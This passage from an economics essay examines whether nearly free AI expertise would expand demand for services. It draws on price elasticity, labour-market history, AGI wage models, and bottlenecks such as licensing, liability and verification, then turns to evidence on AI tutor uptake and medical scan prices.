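### How far the comparison holds for expertise

Cloth, steel, cars and light are all famous successes, and Bessen notes that the "leading industries" of the past were, by definition, the ones that grew quickly. Output per hour in American wheat grew by 2.6% a year in the second half of the nineteenth century, not far behind the 3% in cotton textiles, but people can eat only so much bread. Lebergott's figures show farming falling from nearly three quarters of the labour force in 1800 to 8% in 1960, although the number of farm workers kept rising until 1910, helped by population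 growth and exports. Demand for some expert services may be limited in the way that demand for bread was.

Bessen also ran a broader test that didn't depend on picking successful industries. He compared computer use and job growth across 227 American industries between 1984 and 2007, assuming that demand for manufactured goods was closer to satiation than demand for services. In his main estimate, computer use was associated with about 1% faster job growth a year outside manufacturing and about 3% slower growth within it, but the gain outside manufacturing was too small to distinguish from chance. When he compared each industry only with itself over time, both effects were negative, though manufacturing still did worse. These results moderately support the idea that demand matters, but they provide little evidence about how elastic the demand for law or medicine is.

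Speed is another difference. Gas took from the 1810s to about 1850 to replace candles as Britain's main source of light. Many households couldn't afford to install pipes and had no gas until companies introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s. Electric light became cheaper than gas only in the 1920s, more than 40 years after the first practical bulbs. People therefore had decades to rearrange their lives around cheaper light.

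They may have much less time with AI. In the legal advice example, spending peaks when the price has fallen from $1,000 to $214. That fall would take about 53 years at the rate productivity grew in cotton textiles, but about seven months if the price fell thirteenfold a year, as Kedrosky reports for tokens. Most potential customers would hardly have heard of the service by then. Spending could therefore fall at first, with most of the new use coming later. A model that assumes customers respond instantly can't show this delay.

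The largest risk is measuring elasticity over a small price change and applying it to a huge one. Suppose a law firm in the same example charges $1,000, tries a small discount, and correctly measures an elasticity of 1.58. If it assumes that elasticity holds down to $10, it will expect use to grow more than 1,400-fold and revenue 14-fold. In fact, use would grow about 37-fold and revenue would fall by more than 60%. Even if the advice were free, use could grow at most 44-fold, because the list has only 10,000 uses.

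The same error would have been enormous in lighting. Fouquet and Pearson put the price elasticity in the 1850s at about 1.5. Between 1850 and 2000 the price fell about a thousandfold, so a constant elasticity of 1.5 would have made use per person grow more than 30,000-fold. Use per person actually grew a thousandfold, even though incomes rose to eleven times their earlier level. A forecaster in 1800 could have made the opposite mistake. Light had become much cheaper over the previous 50 years but use had not grown, so the forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the British already had all the light they wanted.

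## Is the amount of work to be done fixed?

The history of lighting suggests that people can find new uses for a service when it becomes cheaper. Many forecasts about AI leave out such new uses. They cover only the tasks people do today and count the ones AI can't do as the work that remains for people.

Hardly anyone defends this fixed-task view as a literal description of the economy, but it has three more careful versions, and evidence against one may not refute the others. Some researchers hold tasks constant for convenience, because they can't measure tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Some forecasters expect demand to grow, but too little over the next decade or so to make up for the work AI takes over. And some people believe that human wants are finite, so cheaper production must eventually mean less work.

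### Adding up today's tasks

A task-exposure study starts from a list of what workers do, usually O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The main tasks it lists for economists include studying data, supervising research and teaching. Researchers rate each task by whether AI could do it or speed it up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

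These figures don't predict job losses. A lawyer who reads leases twice as fast might read twice as many, and we can't tell from the ratings whether she will. The database also doesn't record the leases that no lawyer reads.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned exposure into a forecast for the whole American economy in a 2024 working paper, which he published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem. It holds that a small cost saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of gross domestic product (GDP). If an activity makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as four factors multiplied together. Acemoglu's values were:

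| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI, weighted by wages | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% |
| Labour cost saved on each such task | 27% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years (the product of the four) | 0.66% |

The first two factors mean AI affects 4.6% of tasks, and the other two mean these tasks become 14.4% cheaper. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision and is likely too low for the general models of 2026. The 27% averages the results of two early experiments, one with professional writers and one with customer-service agents. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high because later tasks would be harder for AI to learn, and he lowered his estimate to less than 0.53%.

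The first row leaves out new services, because nobody yet earns wages from providing them. The method also undercounts the gain when people buy more of an existing service, and the error grows as the price falls further. Suppose buyers spend $100 on a service with an elasticity of one. If the price falls by 14.4%, they save $14.40 on what they already buy, but their full gain, including the value of the extra purchases, is about $15.50. If the price falls by 90%, they save $90 but gain about $230. Counting only existing purchases is therefore reasonable for the modest savings that Acemoglu assumed, but not if expertise becomes nearly free.

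In Acemoglu's earlier work with Pascual Restrepo, new tasks help to keep up the demand for labour. But he leaves their benefits out of his estimate because he doubts that AI will produce many good ones within ten years unless the industry changes direction. He thinks much larger gains are possible if companies build tools that give reliable information to nurses, teachers and electricians. He also warns that some new tasks will do harm, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. In one of his illustrations, such tasks raise GDP by 2% and lower welfare by 0.72%.

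*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper promises to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. It argues that wider use of AI in research could by itself double productivity growth. The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's title but less fair to its calculation, since the paper states which savings it counts.

Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), two researchers at Anthropic, estimated the time saved in 100,000 conversations with the company's model Claude, and calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. The three results differ widely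 because they are based on different estimates of how many existing tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. None of them includes what new markets would add.

### The lump of labour

People who predict that AI will leave less work for humans are often told they are committing the "lump of labour" fallacy. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) describes this as the idea that a fixed amount of work determines the number of jobs, so an economy can only reallocate jobs, not create them.

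According to *As Common as Ditchwater*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, David Frederick Schloss coined the phrase "theory of the Lump of Labour" in an 1891 article, "Why Working-Men Dislike Piece Work". He used it to criticise workers who deliberately limited their output. Schloss described a dockyard workman who made washers with a boring machine. When his employer began to pay him by the piece, the man made about twice as many and felt guilty. "I am taking away the work of another man," he said. Schloss replied that by the same reasoning farmers should give up their ploughs and scratch the ground with their fingers.

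Tom Walker points out in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* that Schloss expressly excluded the length of the working day from his charge and was sympathetic to an eight-hour limit. But opponents of shorter hours later used the phrase against people who wanted to share work among more workers, and textbooks, including Paul Samuelson's, taught generations of students to refute the supposed fallacy. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used it against people who expect AI to destroy jobs. He argued that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things and so creates new work.

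The charge is right that the total amount of work can grow. John Cochrane, an American economist, gives the example of women's employment. The share of American women in the labour force rose from 32% in 1950 to 60% in 2000, which on Walker's population figures means about 48 million more women working or looking for work. Walker replies that the share of men in the labour force fell from 86.4% to 74.8% over the same period, though he says it would be presumptuous to conclude that women's entry caused the whole decline. Even if it did, the decline amounts to only about 12 million men, and an economy with a fixed number of jobs could not have absorbed the remaining women.

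Walker's main complaint is that the charge misdescribes the people it is used against. In an open letter on Angry Bear, *Can John Cochrane and Jennifer Rubin handle the truth*, he calls it self-evidently true that the amount of work isn't fixed. But he has found very few accusers who offer any evidence that people support certain policies because they think it is fixed. The accusers usually treat support for the policy as proof of the belief, and then use the belief to explain the support.

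Walker is largely right about shorter hours. The economist Sydney Chapman argued in 1909 that tired workers produce less, so a shorter day could leave output unchanged or even raise it. That argument doesn't assume that the amount of work is fixed. But some workers did express a belief close to the one Schloss described. In the 1860s a labourers' lodge in Bradford warned its members against doing double work because it left others "out of employment all the year round".

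The washer maker was probably right about the next few months in his own dockyard. It needed washers only for the ships it was building, and working faster didn't bring in more orders. But he would have been wrong about Britain over the next 50 years. Robert Hoxie, an American labour economist, drew this distinction in a 1917 book. In the passage that Angry Bear's *Hoxie on "Fixed Group Demand Theory"* (2017) reprints, he accepts the economists' argument for society as a whole in the long run, but says that workers don't live in "society as a whole". They belong to particular groups, and demand for a group's work can stay low for years.

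### Will demand grow soon enough?

A forecaster can therefore reject the lump of labour and still expect AI to replace more work than it creates over the next ten years. This is a claim about elasticity and timing, and it is older than Schloss. *'A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed'*, another post on Angry Bear, traces it to Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish church leader who wrote in 1808 that the quantity of work "does not admit of being much extended" just because labour becomes cheaper. Chalmers allowed for some growth, so in modern terms he thought the elasticity was low.

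In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes defined technological unemployment as the result of labour-saving methods "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He expected it to be temporary, but even if new work eventually appears, that may be little comfort to someone who loses a job this year.

To keep total hours of human work the same, demand may have to grow much faster than in the past. In American cotton textiles, it had to grow by about 2.9% a year. If AI reduced the human time in each legal case by 30% a year, the number of cases would have to grow by 43% a year, or about 35-fold in a decade. People can't change their habits that quickly in every field, and many cases also need a court. For services where AI takes over most of the work within a few years, the forecast that demand for human work will lag behind is quite plausible,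 even if the market eventually becomes much larger.

The forecast is weaker for services where AI makes people's work faster only gradually, or where many customers are already waiting. It also covers only hours of human work, which can shrink even while use of a service grows a great deal.

### Do people run out of wants?

Keynes is also the best-known defender of the idea that wants are limited. In a 1930 essay, he predicted that within a century living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. Bibow's *Towards the Affluent Society* describes the essay as a forecast of three trends: continued growth, a gradual shift away from work, and a change in moral attitudes as society approached abundance.

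*Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of essays by leading economists, credits Keynes with foreseeing the rise in living standards but faults his predictions that the working week would shrink and that people would come to feel they had enough. This is fairly good evidence that people at today's incomes still want more than they have, but it doesn't show that they always will. The collection also says that Keynes neglected inequality, which matters here because someone working 40 hours a week to pay the rent doesn't show that comfortable people always want more.

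Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from the desire to be superior to others, which he thought might be insatiable. That desire could create a lot of demand for AI legal work, since each side in a lawsuit may want a longer brief than the other.

A more hopeful reply is that new products create new ways to be better off. The economist Philip Trammell begins his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare* with an imaginary society where horses are the only good. More horses make its members better off, but only up to a ceiling. Trammell thinks a middle-class person in a rich country today lives better than anyone could with unlimited horses and nothing else. If so, something other than more of the old goods must have raised the ceiling.

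In his model, the welfare from each product rises with the amount consumed but approaches a limit, and total welfare is the sum over all products. For example, if consuming *c* units of a product gives 1 − 1/*c* units of welfare, a person who divides 100 units equally among ten products gets 0.9 from each, or 9 in total. Consuming ten times as much of the same products raises the total only to 9.9, and no amount could raise it above 10. Dividing the original 100 units equally among 20 products raises the total to 16.

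The result depends on the new products differing enough from the old ones. Trammell says a loaf of bread twice the usual size wouldn't raise the ceiling, because people could already buy two loaves. Much of what cheap AI expertise offers may resemble the larger loaf. A $30 lease reading is the same service some tenants already bought for $300, so it helps people who couldn't afford the old price without adding a new kind of want. The argument applies better to services that nobody could buy at any price before.

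Trammell also looks for signs of new products in how people save. People avoid financial risk as if extra money would soon be of little use to them, yet they save even though they expect to be richer in the future. That would make sense if they expected there to be more things worth buying by then. But he acknowledges other explanations, such as habits that become more expensive or wanting to keep up with the neighbours, so these patterns are only weak evidence about how quickly new wants appear.

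Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows where spending could go when old goods become plentiful. In one example, an economy produces only food, and its supply grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, but as they fill up on food they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. Books are a real example, since anyone can get unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* but readers still pay for new books. So people who have enough of one good can keep spending on others, and GDP growth can slow while they still have unmet wants.

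### Could AI do the new work too?

After machines take over farming, people will find work in music if quartets still need human players. But if AI can also supply whatever people want next, unlimited demand won't guarantee anyone a job. Korinek and Suh (2024) study this problem in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task humans can.

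Their model divides work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than those in O*NET, and ranks them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks together, so machines that do some of them well make the remaining human tasks more valuable, and wages rise at first. But as the threshold rises, workers crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually there are too few to occupy everyone, some workers compete directly with machines, and all workers earn only what a machine would.

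This point arrives when the automated share of tasks reaches *K* / (*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings) and *L* is the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that share is about 91%. Wages start to fall earlier. In one example with this ratio, the decline begins when about 83% of tasks are automated, and wages fall by about 85%. Investment in more capital can delay the fall, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

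Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink fast, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

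The main difference between the first scenario and the two AGI scenarios is whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Even without a limit, wages collapse under the parameters Korinek and Suh chose if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year. In another version of the model, a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals slows investment, and wages peak after about ten years even though the tasks never run out.

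These dates and percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured how complex atomistic tasks are. The human brain's finite computing capacity is a good argument for an upper limit on that complexity, but society might also reserve some work for people, such as judging or ministering to a congregation. The model's most useful result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In the baseline AGI scenario, output ends up growing by 18% a year while wages stay at their collapsed level. Buyers never run out of wants and the amount of work done keeps growing, but people no longer earn much by doing it. Wages can therefore collapse in this model even though the amount of work isn't fixed.

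The best historical evidence on the other side comes from new kinds of jobs. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that had not existed in 1940, such as wind turbine technician or mental-health counsellor. It also matched occupations to patents and found that new titles appeared mainly where inventions added to what workers could do, or where demand was growing. Inventions that automated existing tasks did not have this effect, and since 1980 they have reduced demand for labour more strongly than before.

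This is strong evidence against using today's list of jobs to forecast work several decades ahead, but the problem is less serious for a ten-year forecast. If the share of workers in the old titles fell steadily from 100% to 40% over those 78 years, it fell by about 1.2% a year, so roughly a ninth of workers would move into new titles in a decade. Some new titles are also narrower names for work people already did, and the 60% figure doesn't measure how many jobs disappeared.

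Korinek and Suh can accept all of this, because they regard new jobs as new combinations of old atomistic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what they want, writes a request, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI. After 1940, employers filled new jobs with people because no machine could read, judge and learn a new role as well as a person. An AI system that can do those things might fill a new job as soon as somebody invents it.

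## What can keep a service expensive or unused when the expertise is nearly free?

When AI takes over the professional's part of a service, the buyer still has to pay for everything else. If expertise makes up a share *s* of the price and nothing else changes, free expertise lowers the price to 1 − *s* of its old level. With a constant elasticity *e*, use grows by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−*e*):

| Expertise as a share of the price | New price | Growth in use if *e* = 0.2 | Growth in use if *e* = 1 |
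|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% of the old price | 1.07 times | 1.43 times |
| 90% | 10% of the old price | 1.58 times | 10 times |

Use grows tenfold only when expertise makes up a large share of the price and demand responds strongly to price. The share also determines how soon further progress in AI stops lowering the price by much. If expertise accounts for $30 of a $100 service, a tenfold fall in its cost brings the price down to $73, and making the expertise free saves only another $3.

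The formula assumes the other costs stay the same. AI may lower some of them, such as booking and billing, but others may rise because of the extra demand.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose permission for a home extension requires $4,500 of architect's drawings and a $500 visit from a city inspector. The inspectors have time for 1,000 visits a year, and homeowners already use them all. The visit is a complementary input, meaning something a service needs besides expertise. If AI makes the drawings free, many more owners will apply, but the inspectors can still make only 1,000 visits a year. If the city lets its fee rise with demand, the fee will climb to about $5,000, the total price at which just 1,000 owners want permission. If the city keeps the fee at $500, owners will queue. Either way, the number of extensions built won't rise until the city hires more inspectors or changes how they work.

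Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model a whole economy of tasks that depend on one another like this. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links". How easily more of one task can make up for less of another is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they assume is below one. With ten equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, their formula for total output becomes

*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*₁₀)

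If people produce 10 units of each of ten tasks, output is 1. Unlimited amounts of five tasks raise output only to 2, and unlimited amounts of nine raise it to 10, the quantity of the one remaining task.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, who notes that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

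In one of his illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. This result is very sensitive to σ. If half of all tasks, measured by cost, became unlimited and the rest stayed fixed, output under the weak-link formula would rise by 19% with σ = 0.2 but double with σ = 0.5. Nobody knows the right value of σ for work that AI has only just begun to do.

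The other inputs a service needs can also become more expensive while expertise gets cheaper. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s. When productivity rises in some industries, wages tend to rise across the economy, and employers whose workers haven't become more productive must still pay more to keep them. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses this effect, often called Baumol's cost disease, to explain why healthcare and education became more expensive relative to food and televisions.

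A service might cost $100, of which $90 pays for expertise and $10 for someone to visit the customer. If the cost of expertise halves every year while the visitor's wage rises by 3% a year, the price falls to about $13 after seven years and then starts to rise. After ten years the visit accounts for 99% of the price, and better AI lowers it by almost nothing unless it can also replace the visit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same process in AI research, where the tasks that only humans can do become a growing share of the cost and eventually determine how fast the research progresses.

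Baumol's effect depends on rising wages elsewhere. If AI puts many professionals out of work, some of them will look for jobs visiting customers, which could lower the cost of a visit and make the service cheaper.

A bottleneck delays growth rather than capping it if someone can expand it, automate it or design the service to avoid it. History is fairly encouraging, because automation has kept spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the output it gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The estimate is rough, because the researchers identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also finds, in a theoretical model, that the spread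 of automation to new tasks can outweigh the Baumol effect.

The main disagreement is about how long the remaining weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns, but will explode around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, but expects automation to come sooner, raising growth to at least 30% by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks differing views of weak links largely explain why AI researchers expect much faster growth than economists do.

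We can learn little about any one service from a forecast for the whole economy. A tax adviser who works entirely by text may have no important bottleneck left, while a home inspection service could have one for decades.

### Licences

The law creates some bottlenecks. A licensing rule may reserve a task for a qualified person or require that person's signature. Suppose AI prepares a report that used to take a professional an hour, for which she charged $300. The price can fall to about $30 if the law lets her sign after a six-minute review, but it stays at $300 if she must do the whole assessment herself, however good the AI is.

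Better technology can't remove a rule that reserves a task for licensed professionals, though evidence that a system is safe may persuade lawmakers to relax it. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions or providing therapy, while allowing licensed therapists to use it for administrative work. In January 2026, however, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions. Professionals who earn their living from reserved tasks have a reason to resist change, but licensing also protects buyers who can't judge the work for themselves. If lawmakers abolish a licence without replacing that protection, customers will have to do more of the judging themselves.

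Licensing will probably delay many services rather than limit them permanently. States and countries set different rules, so the others can see what happens in a permissive one. But the delay could last much longer than it takes AI to become good enough, because one harmful mistake can delay a change in the law by years.

### Liability

Every task has an expected cost of error, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. If one tax return in 500 contains an error that costs the customer $5,000, errors add an average of $10 to the cost of each return. That is a minor expense for an accountant who charges $300, but ten times the cost of the work for an AI service that spends $1 preparing the return. Cheap labour therefore makes liability a larger part of the price, even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do.

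A seller can try to avoid the cost of mistakes with a disclaimer, but the buyer then bears the harm and should be willing to pay less. Sellers also can't always disclaim responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

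If greater accuracy cut the error rate in the tax example tenfold, the expected cost would drop from $10 to $1. Insurance can spread the remaining cost, but this is harder with AI because a flaw in one system could affect 100,000 returns in the same week, whereas human accountants mostly make separate mistakes. An insurer would have to hold a large reserve against that event or limit how much it covers. Liability is unlikely to block services where mistakes are small or easy to reverse, but it could keep prices high for a long time where a rare error can kill someone or make them lose their home.

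### Knowing whether the work is good

A tenant who pays $30 to have an AI review her lease can't easily tell whether the review is right. If she pays a lawyer $300 to check it, she might as well have hired the lawyer to begin with. She can also rely on the AI and risk a mistake, or sign without advice as before.

Difficulty in judging quality can hold back careful sellers as well as cautious buyers. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed, with the example of used cars, that buyers who can't tell good from bad will pay only for the average. So a company that spends more to make its AI accurate may be unable to charge enough to recover the expense. Trusted brands, guarantees and independent tests can help, but they cost money too.

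Checking is much cheaper when every customer can rely on a single test of the system. A $50,000 test adds 50 cents per customer if 100,000 people use the service. For the 200 cheese makers, it would add $250 each, half the maximum they would pay.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that when several AI agents do a job together, the cost of verifying the job decides whether the arrangement is economical. If that cost grows in proportion to *k*^γ, where *k* is the number of agents or other providers involved, γ must be below one for the arrangement to be economical. Using four times as many agents doubles the cost of checking if γ is 0.5, but multiplies it by eight if γ is 1.5. They expect reusable tests to keep γ low, unless the agents' outputs depend on one another so much that each combination needs its own check. This is a hypothesis rather than a measurement, and both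 researchers founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure.

AI can do some of the checking, such as running a program's tests or comparing every number in a report with its source, and these abilities will keep improving. Hill distinguishes checking work against a criterion from deciding whether the result justifies an action. A company may be able to score a thousand proposals for a few dollars, but someone still has to take responsibility for choosing among them. Checking costs will probably fall quickly where mistakes show up at once, and more slowly where they take years to appear.

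### Who keeps the saving

Lower costs increase use only if buyers get a lower price. Suppose the most people would pay for each use of a service is spread evenly between nothing and $100, and AI cuts the cost of providing it from $60 to zero. If many firms compete, the price falls from $60 to nearly nothing, and the share of possible uses that people buy rises from 40% to almost 100%. A company with no rivals makes the most profit by charging $80 before the change and $50 after it, so it passes on half of the saving and the share rises from 20% to 50%.

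Use grows 2.5-fold in both cases, so market power doesn't necessarily prevent a boom. But it still leaves half of the possible uses unserved when providing them would cost nothing.

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) describes how online course platforms reduced teaching costs before generative AI, through larger classes, automatic grading and less contact with instructors. The degrees they sold with universities cost between a quarter and a half as much as typical American online professional degrees. Students saved a lot, but an online MBA from Illinois still cost $22,000. We don't know the universities' costs, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in teaching costs they kept.

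AI should make it easier for new firms to enter the market, because a small company can rent much the same expertise as a large one. Market power will therefore usually only delay lower prices. A seller can keep prices high for longer if rivals can't copy its licence, customer records or reputation. Sellers also need some profit on each sale to cover their fixed costs.

### The buyer's own effort

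Even a free service takes time. If a student values an hour at $20 and pays $60 for an hour's lesson, the full price is $80. A free AI tutor lowers it to $20. She also still has to notice what she doesn't understand, ask about it and keep going when the answer is difficult.

Tutoring is a good test of this limit because very cheap teaching has been available for years. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) became popular around 2012. Their promoters hoped to teach people around the world who had no access to a good university, and the hope for new markets in cheap expertise is much the same. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente examined the courses that Harvard and MIT offered on the edX platform up to May 2018, which had 12.67 million registrations.

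About 52% of the people who registered for a course never opened it. In 2017–18, only 3.1% of those who did open one completed it. Registration was free, and many people probably just wanted to look around, but only 15% of those who said they intended to finish did so. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46% finished, though they were probably more committed from the start. Of the 1.1 million people who first joined in 2015–16, 12% took another of these courses the following year. Most registrations came from the richest countries.

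Learners still completed courses 30,650 times in 2017–18, so free access had some value. But the large, lasting demand the platforms had hoped for never appeared.

Unlike a video, an AI tutor can respond to an individual student's confusion. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths used the tutor during compulsory daily sessions. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor with younger children. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of an AI tutor in 200 university classes, chosen because uptake there was especially high.

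| AI tutor | Students observed | Used it at least once | How much they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, compulsory maths sessions | 563 | 96% | The median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days |
| Reading tutor, after school | 90 | 61% | 2.2 minutes a week on average |
| Reading tutor, during school | 145 | 53% | 5.2 minutes a week on average |
| University tutor, high-uptake classes | 11,406 | 61% | A median of 5 sessions a semester among users |

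The reading tutor's provider recommended at least 30 minutes a week. The children had scheduled time for it, but most weeks they didn't open it. The ones who used it tended to be the better readers.

Price hardly explains why pupils made so little use of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. The program cost about $15 per pupil a year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring. Nearly every pupil with an active account tried the tutor, but the median pupil asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were just answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk". The program raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises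 without the AI.

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, agrees that the early results were disappointing. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said in an interview in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared the AI tutor to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for pupils to ask for help. Some readers took this as a retreat, and Khan later replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had been describing the first version. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to take part throughout the exercises.

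In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically soon after a page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. The full redesign may help, but it reached schools only after their trial ended.

People have sometimes been more effective than software at getting students to practise. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) covers 83 government boarding schools in India that all had access to Khan Academy. In the schools that also received a full-time supervisor to protect practice time and keep the equipment working, use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. Human support had less effect in the reading trials, where adults or older pupils who sat with the children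 added only about one minute of use a week after school and four minutes during school, with no detectable gain in reading.

A well-designed service can also be worthwhile even when people use it unevenly. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors build AI tools for their own courses. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, although about half of the instructors described uneven use. One said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". The instructors' knowledge and effort were part of the service, so this wasn't a test of AI on its own.

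Students do, however, seem to readily take up a general AI assistant that they can use as they like. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), giving randomly chosen students access raised the share who reported using generative AI by 61 percentage points, though this counts any use, not just regular use. They most often used it to have concepts explained, but also to draft and edit text.

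Low use of tutors is therefore a strong warning about services that depend on the buyer's effort, such as language lessons, physiotherapy exercises or coaching. Lack of motivation could permanently limit the use of these services unless sellers also pay people to keep customers involved. The warning is weaker for services that deliver a finished result, such as a completed tax return, and for adults seeking help with an urgent problem, who are more motivated than children assigned a tutor by their school.

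Even eager customers have limited time, and all the new services will compete for it. A person who uses ten free services that each need half an hour a week has to find five hours a week. Researchers who ask about each service separately may therefore overestimate total demand. AI can reduce the time each service takes by asking fewer questions and doing more without supervision, but the customer then has to trust work she hasn't checked.

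## Could people be scanned far more often?

Being scanned takes much less effort than being tutored, since the customer only has to lie still in a machine for about half an hour. Low motivation is therefore less likely to hold back scanning than tutoring. The larger obstacles are the cost of the machine and doubts about whether healthy people benefit from being scanned.

### How much free reading would save

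Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays one amount for taking an image and another for having a doctor interpret it. The first amount covers the machine, the technician who runs it and the building. The American College of Radiology's *CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables* list both amounts. The rates below include computed tomography (CT), which builds a detailed picture from many X-rays, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses magnets and radio waves. Both cost much more than a simple X-ray.

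| Scan, without contrast dye | Taking the image | Reading it | Fall in price if reading were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, two views | $23.05 | $10.02 | 30% |
| Chest CT | $83.17 | $49.43 | 37% |
| Colon CT | $106.88 | $110.89 | 51% |
| Brain MRI | $127.59 | $67.80 | 35% |
| Abdominal MRI | $127.59 | $66.47 | 34% |
| Chest MRI | $243.83 | $66.47 | 21% |

At Medicare's rates, separate MRI scans of the head, neck, abdomen and pelvis would cost about $842 before any discount for doing them in one visit. Reading the scans accounts for $263 of that. If reading were free, the total would fall to $579, and even with a price elasticity of one, use would grow by only about 45%.

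The government sets these rates, and other buyers often pay far more. AuntMinnie's *Smart Choice MRI promotes low-cost MRI scans* describes a chain that charged $600 for an MRI when the average in its home state of Wisconsin was $2,948. The chain attributed its price to low overheads, since it offered only MRI and employed few people. The $2,348 difference is many times what Medicare pays for reading a scan, so some patients could save more by switching to a cheaper clinic than by having AI read their scans for free.

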